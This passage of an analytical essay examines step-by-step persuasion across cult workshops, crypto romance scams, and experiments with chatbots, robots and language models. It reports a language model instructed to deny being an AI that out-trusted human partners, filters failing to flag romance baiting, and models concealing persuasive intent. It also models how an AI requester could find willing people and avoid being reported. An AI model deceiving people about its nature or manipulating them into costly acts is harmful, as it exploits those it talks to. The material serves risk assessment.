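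The workshops lost nine guests in ten, so they did not overpower people's judgement, though many parents and journalists at the time accused the movement of brainwashing. Iannaccone adds that Barker found no evidence that the movement kidnapped or confined recruits, or deprived them of sleep. Members did put pressure on guests by never leaving them alone and constantly complimenting them. One member in Liverpool told Barker that she had a beautiful nose. The Spectator's reviewer thought these methods worked "a bit, but not very well".

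Critics of the movement replied that 4 percent is a remarkable yield for one weekend, since only about 1 percent of the audience came forward at the evangelist Billy Graham's rallies, and those people went back to their jobs and families. The comparison is unfair because someone who agrees to spend a weekend with a religious group is already more interested than the average person in a stadium. A better objection is that Barker studied Britain, and the British figures may understate what happened at the movement's camp at Boonville in California, which had a reputation for more systematic and effective recruiting.

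### Were the members changed or selected?

The dropout figures show that the workshops filtered out less willing people, but the workshops may also have changed those who stayed. In both studies, people were less likely to leave after joining than before. This could be because members had invested more, and each sacrifice made the next one easier. But the same pattern would appear if the workshops changed no one, because the least willing leave first.

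Barker collected unusually good evidence on this question. She recalls in *Stepping out of the Ivory Tower* (2011) that the movement suggested a study, but about two years passed before she could start on her own terms, which included independent funding and a complete list of British members. She chose interviewees at random from that list, and the interviews usually lasted eight hours or more. She also lived in the movement's centres for days or weeks at a time and gave questionnaires to members and control groups. The survey catalogue British Religion in Numbers lists samples of 224 British members, 217 workshop attendees and 1,621 workshop applicants.

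Barker found that people whose troubled histories might have made them easy to influence tended to turn the movement down or leave soon after joining. Those who stayed had often already been looking for a religious or communal life. This is nearly the opposite of what we would expect if the workshops had succeeded by overwhelming suggestible people, so it favours selection. But members were describing their past after they had joined, and finding a cause may have led some to remember searching for one even if they hadn't.

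Galanter's guests who dropped out late felt about as close to the group as those who joined, but they had stronger ties to people outside it. The joiners may have been lonelier when they arrived, or the workshops may have weakened their ties to friends and family.

A fairer test would have offered workshop places by lottery and compared the winners with the losers some years later. Even that would show only that workshops matter, which is hard to doubt, since almost nobody joins a movement they know nothing about. The workshop figures can't isolate a foot-in-the-door effect because guests listened to days of lectures and made friends, and either could win someone over without earlier small commitments.

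*A Social Psychological Critique of "Brainwashing" Claims* describes recruits as active agents who negotiate with a group and sometimes influence it, and it objects to treating them as passive. On this view, guests use a workshop to try out the movement, and most decide against it.

Some sociologists think high-pressure groups are better at keeping members than at winning them. Leaving can mean losing a home, friends and a livelihood at once, and these potential losses can grow over time even if the member's self-image stays the same. But more than half of the joiners Barker studied left within two years, so many people evidently found the losses bearable.

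By the time guests joined, they had lived alongside members and seen much of what full-time membership involved. Unlike most victims of investment fraud, they knew what they were giving up, such as a job or a degree, though they may have misjudged how they would feel about it later.

### The stages of an investment scam

In the costliest type of online fraud reported to the FBI, scammers persuade people to invest in cryptocurrency on a fake trading platform. Researchers call it romance baiting when the scammer first poses as a friend or romantic partner. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues interviewed five victims and 145 people from inside scam operations in Southeast Asia, most of them low-level workers whom traffickers had forced into the job. The table combines their account with the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which covers complaints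 to the agency's Internet Crime Complaint Center.

| Stage | What the scammer does | What the victim seems to risk |
|---|---|---|
| Contact | Sends a "wrong number" text, or a message on social media or a dating app | A minute |
| Trust | Chats daily for weeks or months, and mentions successful investments | Some time, in good company |
| Small deposit | Introduces a trading platform that the scammers control | A sum the victim can afford |
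| Apparent profit | Displays false gains, and often allows a small withdrawal | Nothing, since the money seems to be growing |
| Larger deposits | Presses the victim to act quickly, and may offer a loan | Savings, in what looks like a good investment |
| Fees to withdraw | Demands "taxes" or charges before releasing the balance, then disappears | A fraction of what the victim expects to get back |

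Two victims who spoke to the Indianapolis television station WRTV for *Crypto balances skyrocketed, but cashing out was impossible* had both started with small investments. Their money seemed to multiply almost immediately, but the profits shown on the screen were not real.

In 2025 the FBI received 61,559 complaints about cryptocurrency investment fraud, with reported losses of $7.2 billion, or about $117,000 per complaint. Complaints rose by 48 percent from 2024 and losses by 25 percent. People aged 60 and over lost about $202,000 per complaint, and people in their twenties, who usually have less money, lost about $25,000. Reported losses from all investment fraud were $8.6 billion, out of $20.9 billion for all internet crime.

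The FBI recorded another $929 million in losses from romance and similar confidence fraud. It gives each complaint only one crime type, so these totals don't show how many investment scams began with a courtship. Many victims never report their losses, according to Gizmodo's *Crypto Investment Scams Were the Most Costly Type of Fraud* (2026), so the true total is probably larger. But the average loss may be smaller than the complaints suggest if people who lose a few hundred dollars are less likely to report it.

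These figures cover only people who complained. They don't show how many people received the first message, how many replied, or how many stopped after a small deposit, so we can't calculate dropout rates like those for the workshops.

### Costs that victims do not see

Someone who sells a house to fund one of these scams has gone from a tier 1 reply to a tier 4 loss. Whether they had become willing to bear that loss depends on what they thought they were doing. The FBI has some evidence from Operation Level Up, in which agents identify and warn people who are in the middle of a cryptocurrency scam. Of the 3,780 victims they warned in 2025, 78 percent had not known that it was a scam. The law firm Orrick (2025) reports a similar figure, 77 percent, for the 6,475 victims warned between January 2024 and June 2025. An agent told NBC Miami that most victims believe they are investing with a trusted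 friend or romantic partner.

According to an FBI account republished by Texas Border Business, three victims invested no more money after agents warned them about the scam. One told agents that he had been planning to invest another $1 million. Another had planned to sell her home to raise $500,000, and a third had withdrawn $500,000 from a retirement account. If the earlier steps had made these people willing to lose their savings, learning the truth should have made little difference. They had agreed to an investment whose cost the scammers had hidden.

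The FBI chose which cases to publicise, and nobody knows how many of these victims would have stopped without a call. The 78 percent figure is also probably too high for victims in general, because people who realise they are being scammed tend to stop paying, so agents are less likely to find them while a scam is under way.

More than one in five of the victims whom agents warned already knew about the fraud. FOX 26 Houston's *Operation Level Up* notes that some people keep dealing with scammers even after reporting them. Sunk costs, affection, or the hope of getting the money back may explain part of this. These people are better evidence of escalating commitment than victims who stop as soon as they learn the truth.

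#### How a small success misleads

The early steps still matter, because they give the victim false evidence. A cautious person might test the platform by withdrawing some money, and scammers often allow it. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the person starts out thinking there is an even chance that the platform is genuine. They assume that a genuine platform always pays, and that a fraudulent one would pay only one time in ten. After a successful withdrawal, their estimate that the platform is genuine should rise to

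0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1) ≈ 0.91.

But if fraudulent platforms in fact allow nine out of ten small withdrawals, the correct estimate is

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9) ≈ 0.53.

The victim reasons soundly from a false belief about how scammers behave. As in Rittle's vending-machine experiment, a step that ends well may make the next one look safer without changing how people see themselves.

Victims' belief that their balance is real can explain why they pay withdrawal fees more simply than sunk costs can. Suppose an account shows $500,000 and the platform demands $50,000 in tax to release it. Paying is worth the risk on average for anyone who thinks the chance of getting the balance is better than one in ten, however much they have already put in. Past payments may add to the pressure.

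Scammers also return to people who know they have lost money. In 2025 the FBI received 10,516 complaints about false offers to recover stolen cryptocurrency. Reported losses came to $1.4 billion, though some of that may be from the original scams. The FBI has warned of scammers who pose as its staff on social media to defraud past victims again. These victims know the first scheme was a fraud, but the cost of the new one is also hidden from them.

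#### Crimes committed unknowingly, and costs that victims do see

Deception can also lead people into tier 5 acts. In March 2025 an older person in Missouri who was buying a property received false instructions to pay more than $1.3 million into a bank account. Other scammers had deceived the account holder, who had been told to send $1 million on to Hong Kong. Knowingly moving stolen money is a serious crime, but the account holder was more like the courier who thinks a parcel holds documents.

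In sextortion, by contrast, victims can see the harm. Criminals often pose as someone interested in a relationship, obtain an intimate image, and threaten to publish it unless the victim sends more. The first act gives the criminals something to threaten the victim with, as in the earlier example of the visitor without a badge. The FBI received more than 75,000 reports of sextortion in 2025.

### Messages that only the credulous answer

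Many of the best-known scam emails are absurd, although we would expect scammers who relied on foot-in-the-door to make their first message as easy to accept as possible. In *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, the Microsoft researcher Cormac Herley (2012) looked at emails that promise a share of a hidden fortune. Of those on a website that collects them, 51 percent mentioned Nigeria and another 34 percent mentioned another West African country. The senders could have claimed to be anywhere, and Nigeria was already closely associated with this fraud.

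Herley's explanation starts from the scammer's costs. Sending the email costs almost nothing, but each reply leads to a long correspondence, and many people back out before paying. Let *d* be the share of people who would go on to pay, *G* the net gain from each of them, and *C* the cost of pursuing someone who pays nothing. Pursuing everyone is profitable only if

d > C / (G + C)

If one person in 100 would pay, pursuing everyone is profitable only if the gain from each payer is more than 99 times the cost of pursuing each person who won't pay. When likely payers are rarer than that, the scammer has to avoid wasting time on everyone else. Scammers can't see who is credulous, but credulous people reveal themselves by replying to an absurd email. Anyone who recognises the fraud, looks it up or asks a sensible friend will not reply.

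A scam email that attracts fewer victims can earn more. Suppose each victim yields $2,000 and each failed correspondence costs $20.

| First email | Replies | Victims | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | 1,000 | 20 | 20 × $2,000 − 980 × $20 = $20,400 |
| Absurd | 100 | 15 | 15 × $2,000 − 85 × $20 = $28,300 |

With the absurd email, the scammer loses five victims but avoids corresponding with 895 people who would not have paid. The email makes nobody more willing to pay, so the higher profit comes entirely from selecting who replies.

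Herley's model shows that absurd emails could be profitable, but it includes no data on what scammers earn or why they write as they do. Scammers may just copy emails that have worked for others, and profitable wording would spread that way even if nobody understood why it worked.

Romance baiting begins with a harmless message, so scammers screen targets after contact begins. In the first few conversations, workers find out a target's age, job, family background and investment experience, and their team then decides whether to continue. They drop people who have little money, seldom reply or keep expressing doubts. Gressel and colleagues found that 87 percent of the staff in one division of about 300 people in Myanmar worked on making contact and building trust.

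Herley's formula may explain why these operations can start with a wider range of people. Suppose a victim is worth $117,000, the average loss in the FBI's complaints, and it costs $500 to court someone who never pays. The scam would break even with one victim in about 235 people. If a language model could do the courting for $5 a person, one in about 23,400 would be enough, and scammers would have much less reason to drop people who express doubts. But insiders told Gressel and colleagues in 2024 and 2025 that trafficked workers were still cheaper than AI.

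The same reasoning suggests wasting scammers' time as a defence. Some people already do this by pretending to be interested, which lowers the share of replies worth pursuing. In one of Herley's examples, cutting the share of potential victims by a factor of 10 cuts the number of successful frauds by a factor of 45, because the scammer also has to become more selective.

### A language model in the scammer's place

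Gressel and colleagues also tested whether a language model could build the trust that a romance-baiting scam depends on. They recruited volunteers from a university community and related networks, telling them the study was about how people form relationships online. For seven days, each participant exchanged WhatsApp messages with two partners, for at least 15 minutes a day with each. One partner was a university employee with six hours of training, and the other was a language model instructed to deny being an AI.

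Both partners followed a seven-day plan based on scammers' playbooks, but the researchers limited the relationship to friendship. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote most of the AI partner's messages. Other software delayed its replies, broke up long ones, added small typing errors and restarted the conversation after long silences. On the last day, each partner tried to persuade the participant to install a harmless app.

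Of the 32 people who began the main study, 22 finished (14 women and 8 men, from 12 countries). Afterwards they rated both partners on standard trust questionnaires, and the language model scored higher on every measure.

| Trust measure | Likelihood of a gap this large by chance |
|---|---|
| Emotional trust | 0.4% |
| Feeling of connection | 2.0% |
| Reliability | 7.6% |
| Trust in online communication | 8.5% |
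| Overall score (average of the others) | 0.7% |

The model also got more people to install its app, ten of 22 (46 percent) compared with four (18 percent) for the human partners. The same participants received both requests, so the strength of this evidence depends on how many agreed to both. If all four who agreed to the human's request also agreed to the model's, a gap this large would occur by chance about 3 percent of the time. If nobody agreed to both, it would occur about 18 percent of the time.

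With so few people, the rates are also very uncertain. The model's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 27 to 65 percent, and the human partners' from 7 to 39 percent. The study is therefore reasonable evidence that a 2025 model could win at least as much trust in a week as briefly trained amateurs, but weaker evidence that the model was better at getting people to act, and it can't show how much better.

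Other differences between the partners may have contributed to the gap. The human partners recommended a puzzle app and the model a productivity app, which some participants may have found more useful. The university employees were doing the task as part of their ordinary work, whereas real scammers have months of practice and may face violence if they miss their quotas. The model may also have benefited from being more available and attentive. Participants sent it 70 to 80 percent of their messages, and one called its company "almost addictive". That attentiveness would help a scammer too, but it doesn't mean the model's arguments were more persuasive.

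The study also had no control group that was asked to install an app without a week of conversation first, so we can't tell whether the conversations made people more willing. Participants also knew they were in a university study, which may have made the app seem safe. Installing it was a tier 1 act, and Gressel and colleagues say their compliance rates do not predict financial losses.

Some participants briefly suspected that their partner was an AI, but nearly all of them accepted its excuses. When the researchers revealed that one partner had been a language model, 20 of the 22 participants correctly identified which one. Gressel and colleagues attribute this mainly to hindsight. But guessing would have produced about 11 correct answers, so participants must have noticed differences between the partners, even if they dismissed them at the time.

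Like victims, automated safety filters had trouble recognising romance baiting because each early message looks harmless. The researchers ran 250 invented romance-baiting conversations through three commercial filters. One flagged 18.8 percent and the others about 2 percent or less, and every flag was for an innocent remark that the filter had mistaken for something else, such as harassment. One of these filters caught 97.6 percent of invented tax scams, which rely on open threats. To recognise romance baiting, a filter would probably have to follow the whole conversation and notice when a new friendship turns towards investments.

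Scam operations already use language models, mainly to help human workers. All 34 insiders interviewed from late 2024 onwards reported using ChatGPT in their daily work, mostly to translate, polish and draft messages. None described a fully automated scam. Once a victim trusts the worker, the operation hands the conversation to a senior human specialist who asks for the large sums, because a mistake at that point could waste weeks of preparation.

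## Requests in steps from chatbots, robots and language models

In the romance-scam trial, a language model got ten of 22 people to install an app after a week of conversation. Researchers have tested whether people grant requests made by or through machines since at least 2001. In the early experiments, the request was mostly for a few minutes of someone's time, and in several of them a small request came first. Since 2025, researchers have run much larger experiments in which they count signatures and donations after conversations with a language model.

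### Web pages and avatars

Even a plain website can make requests in steps. For *Fund-Raising on the Web* (2001), researchers picked 1,008 people at random from email lists and invited them to a website supporting a humanitarian organisation. Some visitors went straight to a donation request, while others were first asked to sign a petition. Those who saw the petition first were more likely to comply with the donation request. Nobody was talking to them or waiting for an answer, so embarrassment at refusing someone can't explain much of the difference.

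Masli and Terveen, in *Evaluating Compliance-Without-Pressure Techniques for Increasing Participation in Online Communities*, tested foot-in-the-door and low-ball on users of Cyclopath, a geographic wiki. Both techniques succeeded, and low-ball led users to do more work than foot-in-the-door did. Low-ball also has the larger average effect when people make the requests. But people who use a wiki probably think it is worth improving, so these users needed little persuasion.

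In 2009 the psychologists Eastwick and Gardner tested foot-in-the-door in There.com, a virtual world where players appear as avatars. An experimenter using an avatar told players he or she was on a photo scavenger hunt. The experimenter asked some players for permission to take a screenshot, then asked them to teleport to a virtual Rio for another. Players who had allowed the first screenshot were more willing to go to Rio than players who heard only the second request.

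*To Be or Not Be Human-Like in Virtual World* (2020) describes a repeat of this experiment with 487 players of Second Life, another virtual world. The experimenter appeared as a man, a woman, a flower, a balloon or a cube.

| Experimenter's avatar | Agreed to go to Rio, asked outright | Agreed to go to Rio, after allowing a screenshot |
|---|---|---|
| Man or woman | 26 of 80 (32.5%) | 57 of 80 (71.3%) |
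| Flower, balloon or cube | 43 of 120 (35.8%) | 47 of 120 (39.2%) |

The small request seems to have worked only for avatars that looked human. However, the right-hand column leaves out the 87 players who refused the screenshot (30 percent of those asked). This is the same unfair comparison as in the sticker example, and Eastwick and Gardner made it too. If the 87 count as refusals, 104 of 287 players (36 percent) agreed after the small request, against 69 of 200 (34.5 percent) without it, so the small request made almost no difference overall.

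The published figures don't show which avatars the 87 players refused. If 30 percent of the players approached by each avatar refused, about 50 percent would have agreed to go to Rio with a human figure, and about 27 percent with an object. The effect for human figures would shrink from 39 percentage points to 17, which is still more than chance would usually produce. For objects, asking outright would have led more players to agree, though chance could explain that difference.

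The paper also states that a first request made compliance five times as likely. But five is an odds ratio, and it applies only to the human figures. The risk ratio for those figures is 2.2, even excluding the players who refused the screenshot.

A person controlled the avatar in both virtual worlds, so the experiments show how people respond to a stranger they can't see. That is relevant to a machine that sends messages, but the experiments don't test how people respond to a machine.

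### A customer-service chatbot

Adam, Wessel and Benlian (2021), in *AI-based chatbots in customer service and their effects on user compliance*, studied requests from a bank's chatbot that was openly software. Participants asked it whether their debit card would work in the United States. After answering, the chatbot asked some of them to rate the conversation with one to five stars, then immediately asked whether they would fill in a five-to-seven-minute questionnaire on the same subject. Other participants received only the questionnaire request.

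The chatbot also behaved more like a person with some participants. It called itself Alex, asked how they were, responded to what they said, and asked for feedback to improve "itself" rather than the service.

| Chatbot | Agreed to the questionnaire, no earlier request | Agreed to the questionnaire, after the rating |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 63% | 77% |
| Human-like | 84% | 95% |

The human-like manner raised compliance by about 20 percentage points, more than the rating did. Adam and colleagues explain this with the "computers are social actors" theory, according to which people apply the rules of human conversation to machines even when they know machines have no feelings. The rating helped the plain chatbot about as much as the human-like one, whereas in Second Life it mattered a great deal whether the requester looked human. Fluent language may be enough to make software seem like someone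 to cooperate with, even if it has no face.

In a study by Chartrand and colleagues, making a second request straight after the first put people off. It didn't here, perhaps because the questionnaire continued the task that the rating had begun.

The effect of the rating is less certain than the table suggests, because Adam and colleagues excluded 22 people who declined to give one. Before that exclusion, 179 participants had finished the experiment and passed its checks. If about half of them were asked for a rating, roughly a quarter of that half refused. Counting all 22 as refusing the questionnaire too would put agreement at about 65 percent with the earlier request and 73 or 74 percent without it. The two rates would be equal if about eight of the 22 had agreed to the questionnaire.

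Like the Palo Alto experiments, this one measured only verbal compliance. The chatbot conversation stopped as soon as participants clicked "yes" or "no".

### Robots that ask, and a robot that gives orders

In 2019, Lee and Liang reported that foot-in-the-door also works in conversation with a robot. In some other experiments, a robot made a single request or gave a series of orders, and people had to do more than click to comply.

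In *A Matter of Height* (2025), participants finished a computer task and learned that the experiment was over. While they waited for their credits, a wheeled service table entered the room carrying a tablet with an invitation to volunteer for a 300-question questionnaire, which would take 25 minutes at five seconds a question. The table was either 95 or 132 centimetres high. More people complied when it was shorter, which suggests that a machine need not look imposing to get people to do tedious work. The experiment didn't include a smaller request beforehand, so it can't show whether one would have increased compliance.

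In *Obedience to robot. Humanoid robot as an experimenter in Milgram paradigm* (Grzyb, Maj and Doliński, 2023), a humanoid robot took the place of Milgram's experimenter and made a far more serious request. Twenty people took orders from the robot and 20 from a professor. Each was told to press ten buttons in turn, up to 150 volts, and believed that they were shocking someone in the next room. In each group, 18 of the 20 pressed all ten. According to Science in Poland's *People will do harm when a robot tells them to*, the two who refused the robot stopped at the eighth button, and the two who refused the professor stopped at the seventh and the ninth.

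The identical rates are limited evidence of equal authority, because with 20 people in each group, the true rates could easily differ by as much as 20 percentage points. The participants had also volunteered for a university's study, so they may have been obeying the university rather than the person or robot that read out its instructions. A robot making the same request in the street would have only its own authority.

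Maj told Science in Poland that people are willing to inflict more and more pain if a robot escalates its demands. The participants did so, but the experiment doesn't show that the escalation was the cause, because everyone went through the same ten steps and nobody was ordered to start at 150 volts. When a human experimenter gave the order for 150 volts, leaving out the earlier steps made no detectable difference.

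A machine is more likely to supervise dull work than to order electric shocks. Maj, Grzyb and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing obedience and efficiency in tedious task performance*, compared a humanoid robot and a human as supervisors, and participants again showed considerable obedience to the robot.

People may follow a machine even when their own safety is at stake. Science in Poland mentions research on evacuating a burning building, in which a robot suggested escaping through a dark room with no visible exit and most people followed its suggestion. In a real fire, this could have put them in tier 5. But they presumably thought the robot knew the way out, so, like the courier with the parcel, they misjudged the danger rather than knowingly accepting it.

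### Signatures and donations after talking to a language model

The best evidence on what language models can get people to do comes from two sets of experiments by researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute and several universities. Both sets compared persuasive conversations with neutral ones and recorded what people did afterwards.

In the petition experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues recruited 14,779 British adults in September 2025 and March 2026. Participants talked with leading models from several companies for about seven minutes on average. The models were instructed not to reveal that they were trying to persuade. A signature counted only if the participant went to a separate website, entered their name and email address, and agreed to receive updates from the campaign group. The petitions covered subjects such as nuclear disarmament, facial recognition and the treatment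 of pigs.

In the other set, Hackenburg and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 compete with 18 professional canvassers at raising money for Save the Children. After a text conversation, participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. The canvassers earned £140 an hour and came from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years.

| Act | Average increase over a neutral conversation |
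|---|---|
| Signing a petition, 2025 | 12.8 percentage points |
| Signing a petition, 2026 | 19.7 percentage points |
| Giving part of a bonus of £0.50 to £4 to the campaign group | 8 pence |
| Clicking up to 100 times to raise money for the group | 2.3 clicks |
| Giving part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, after talking to the model | 21 pence |
| The same, after talking to a canvasser | 7 pence |

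The effects on behaviour are clear, and the model raised about three times as much extra money as the canvassers. That difference might change in a medium that suited the canvassers better than text. The clicking task was the only act that required sustained effort, and its result was the least secure. When the researchers left out the petition on child poverty, the increase was no longer statistically significant.

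#### A ladder of promises

One approach in the 2026 petition experiment closely resembles foot-in-the-door. The model led participants through increasingly strong verbal commitments, first to values they shared, then to what they intended to do, and finally to an explicit pledge. This raised the signing rate by 20.6 percentage points compared with a neutral conversation.

Comparing the ladder with other persuasive conversations is a better test of whether steps matter. Helping people plan when and how they would act raised signing by 21.2 points, giving them facts about the issue raised it by 16.2, and letting the model choose freely among all the methods raised it by 23.7. The ladder therefore did about as well as methods that involve no escalation. About 1,000 people received each approach, so chance could shift the gap between any two by roughly four points, and a small advantage for the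 ladder could have gone unnoticed.

The sequence of requests also lasted only a few minutes and involved only words. Participants did no small favour first, and the model made no larger request the following week. Freedman and Fraser found that answering the soap questions seemed to matter more than agreeing to answer them, so a series of increasingly large favours over several days might work better than a series of promises. None of these language-model experiments tested this.

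#### Changed minds and changed behaviour

Most research on AI persuasion measures opinions, but the petition experiments suggest that opinions predict acts poorly. In 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues compared 15 combinations of model and type of conversation. A combination's effect on support for a petition was almost uncorrelated with its effect on signing (r = 0.05). How much people felt they had learned correlated strongly with changes in opinion (r = 0.87) but not with signing (r = −0.15).

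With only 15 combinations, the true correlation between the effects on opinions and on signing could plausibly be as high as 0.5. But the correlation was similar across the eight approaches in the 2026 experiment (r = 0.18). The conversations also changed opinions mainly among people who did not yet support the cause, and behaviour mainly among those who did. A model that is good at getting sympathisers to act could therefore appear harmless in a safety test that measures only opinions.

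In the experiments on AI risk that matter most here, the equivalent of a sympathiser would be someone already inclined to commit a dangerous act. Hardly anyone already wants to give a stranger access to their employer's network, so the increases in petition signing are probably a poor guide to how often people would do it.

#### The costliest acts so far

The most that people gave up after these conversations was a name and email address, or part of a bonus of at most £4. Both belong in tier 1. For comparison, the canvassers' firm had raised £824,297 for Save the Children from 22,583 donors, or about £36.50 each. The model's 21 pence came from money that participants had only just been promised, which is easier to give away than savings. Hackenburg and colleagues also cite an experiment in which AI persuaded people to make purchases.

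The service table's questionnaire took more time and comes closest to tier 2 without the pay. The shocks that people gave on a robot's orders were more serious than either, but the apparent harm was to somebody else. No machine in these experiments got a person to knowingly risk their job, savings or liberty. Researchers could not ethically have asked people to do that, so we can't infer that a machine would fail to persuade them.

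### Months later

The donation experiment also followed people longer than the foot-in-the-door studies Burger reviewed. About four and a half months after the conversations, Hackenburg and colleagues gave participants another chance to donate. Neither the model nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on this new decision.

Changes in opinion lasted slightly better. In the same team's experiments on political issues, the model shifted people's views by 12.9 points on a 100-point scale immediately after the conversation, and 1.9 points of this remained after five to ten months. The human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero.

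Self-perception theory predicts that people who give once come to see themselves as donors and give more readily the next time. The follow-up is only a weak test of this, because the model persuaded only about six more people in every hundred to give something than the canvassers did. If each of those six had become 13 percentage points more likely to give again, the share of donors in the whole group would have risen by less than one point, far too little to detect.

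A requester who wanted a costly act months after a first conversation would therefore probably have to keep in touch. That takes a lot of work for a human recruiter, but much less with software.

### What a machine adds, and what it lacks

A language model's clearest advantage is speed. In the political conversations, its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while elite debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the model write as briefly and slowly as a person, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Its lead came from how much information it could supply. Giving people facts increased petition signing, but no more than other approaches did, so this advantage may matter less for acts than for opinions.

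People were also bad at noticing when their partner's claims were false. The share of inaccurate claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to whether participants felt their partner had lied (r = 0.05). This may matter more for costly acts than the signatures do. Most victims of investment scams lose their savings because they misjudge what they are doing, so a requester who can make false claims without arousing suspicion doesn't need to make anyone more willing to take risks.

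Tailoring seems to add little. When the model could choose whichever methods suited the person, it raised signing by only 2.5 points more than the best single method, a gap that chance could produce. But the model had only a few minutes to learn about each participant, and a system that had read someone's messages for a year might do much better.

Software could be useful for making a long series of requests because it can wait two weeks between them, keep an exact record of every favour, and remind people of those favours at the right moment. It could also pose as several requesters without anyone else knowing the plan. It is reasonable to infer from experiments with human requesters that these abilities would help, but nobody has measured how much they would add to a machine's success.

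A machine that only sends messages most obviously lacks physical presence, and obedience to Milgram's experimenter fell sharply when he gave his orders by telephone. The machine also has no recognised authority of its own, though it might get some from the organisation that uses it. The robot in the Polish experiment had a university's backing, and a company that puts an AI system in charge of assigning work gives it a manager's authority over the people it instructs.

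An AI also has to reach people and hold their attention. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that many platforms restrict access with identity checks, and that the political conversations in their study lasted a median of 14 minutes with people who were paid to take part. A stranger who receives the same messages unprompted may never reply. The researchers also note that labeling messages as AI-written has not been found to make them less persuasive, so labels seem to offer little protection.

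### Asking a thousand people

Being able to hold many conversations at once may matter more than being persuasive in each of them. Suppose that one person in 1,000 would grant some grave request, and that each person decides independently. If *p* is the chance that one person agrees and *n* is the number of people asked, the chance of at least one yes is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ = 1 − 0.999^1,000 ≈ 63 percent.

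If a small first request multiplies each person's chance of agreeing by 1.47, the risk ratio from Burger's review, *p* rises to 0.00147. The requester could get the same result by asking more people outright.

| Method | Chance of at least one yes |
|---|---|
| Ask 1,000 people outright | 63% |
| Make a small request of 1,000 people first | 77% |
| Ask 1,470 people outright | 77% |

When any willing person will do, a risk ratio of 1.47 gets as many people to agree as asking 47 percent more people once. Asking in steps may even take more work, because approaching 1,000 people twice takes 2,000 contacts instead of 1,470.

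The calculation is generous to foot-in-the-door, since no study has shown that the ratio of 1.47 carries over to grave acts.

Assuming independence may also overstate the chance of success. Nobody knows the true rate for a given request, and an error in the estimate would affect every approach. Suppose it is equally likely that one person in 500 would agree and that nobody would. The average rate is still one in 1,000, but the chance of at least one yes falls from 63 to 43 percent. A single news story could also warn thousands of people and lead them all to refuse.

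#### The risk of a report

Asking more people also gives more of them a chance to raise the alarm. If each approach has a 1 percent chance of leading to a report, the chance that 1,000 approaches all go unreported is

0.99^1,000 ≈ 0.004 percent,

or about one in 23,000. A report may come too late, or the police may ignore it, so this is not the chance that the scheme fails. But suppose that the requester approaches people one at a time and that the first report ends everything. If each person either agrees (0.1 percent), reports the request (1 percent) or does neither, the chance that somebody agrees before anyone reports is

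0.001 / (0.001 + 0.01) ≈ 9 percent.

A risk ratio of 1.47 would raise the chance of a yes before any report only from 9 to 13 percent. Small requests could help much more by limiting who hears the grave request. If harmless opening steps reduced the 1,000 people to 50, without losing anyone who would finally agree or making anyone suspicious, about one in 50 of those remaining would grant the grave request. The chance that none of the 50 reports it would be 61 percent, and the chance of a yes before any report would rise to about 52 percent.

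The steps in this example change nobody's willingness, so the requester gains only by finding people who were already willing. The assumptions favour the requester, because real opening steps lose some willing people and make others wary. Even so, the example shows why watching only for the grave request may be too late. To detect the approach earlier, someone would have to notice that one source was making small, odd requests of many people, most of whom had no reason to complain.

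#### When particular people must agree

Asking more people helps far less when the requester needs specific people, such as the two officers who must both approve a bank transfer. Asking strangers doesn't make either officer more likely to agree. If the officers decide independently, the chance that both approve is the product of their individual chances.

| People who must all agree | Chance if asked outright | Chance with a risk ratio of 1.47 for each |
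|---|---|---|
| One | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 680 |
| Two | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 463,000 |
| Three | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 315 million |

Here the effect of a first request compounds. It more than doubles the chance with two people and more than triples it with three, but the chances remain tiny. A persuader would need a far larger effect than any foot-in-the-door experiment has found, or would have to deceive the officers about what they were approving. With only two or three people to approach, the persuader would also run little risk of being reported.

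The protection depends on the officers deciding independently. If the second signs whatever the first has signed, the chance returns to about one in 1,000. The requester could also try other banks with the same rule, and would then need to persuade only one of many pairs of officers.
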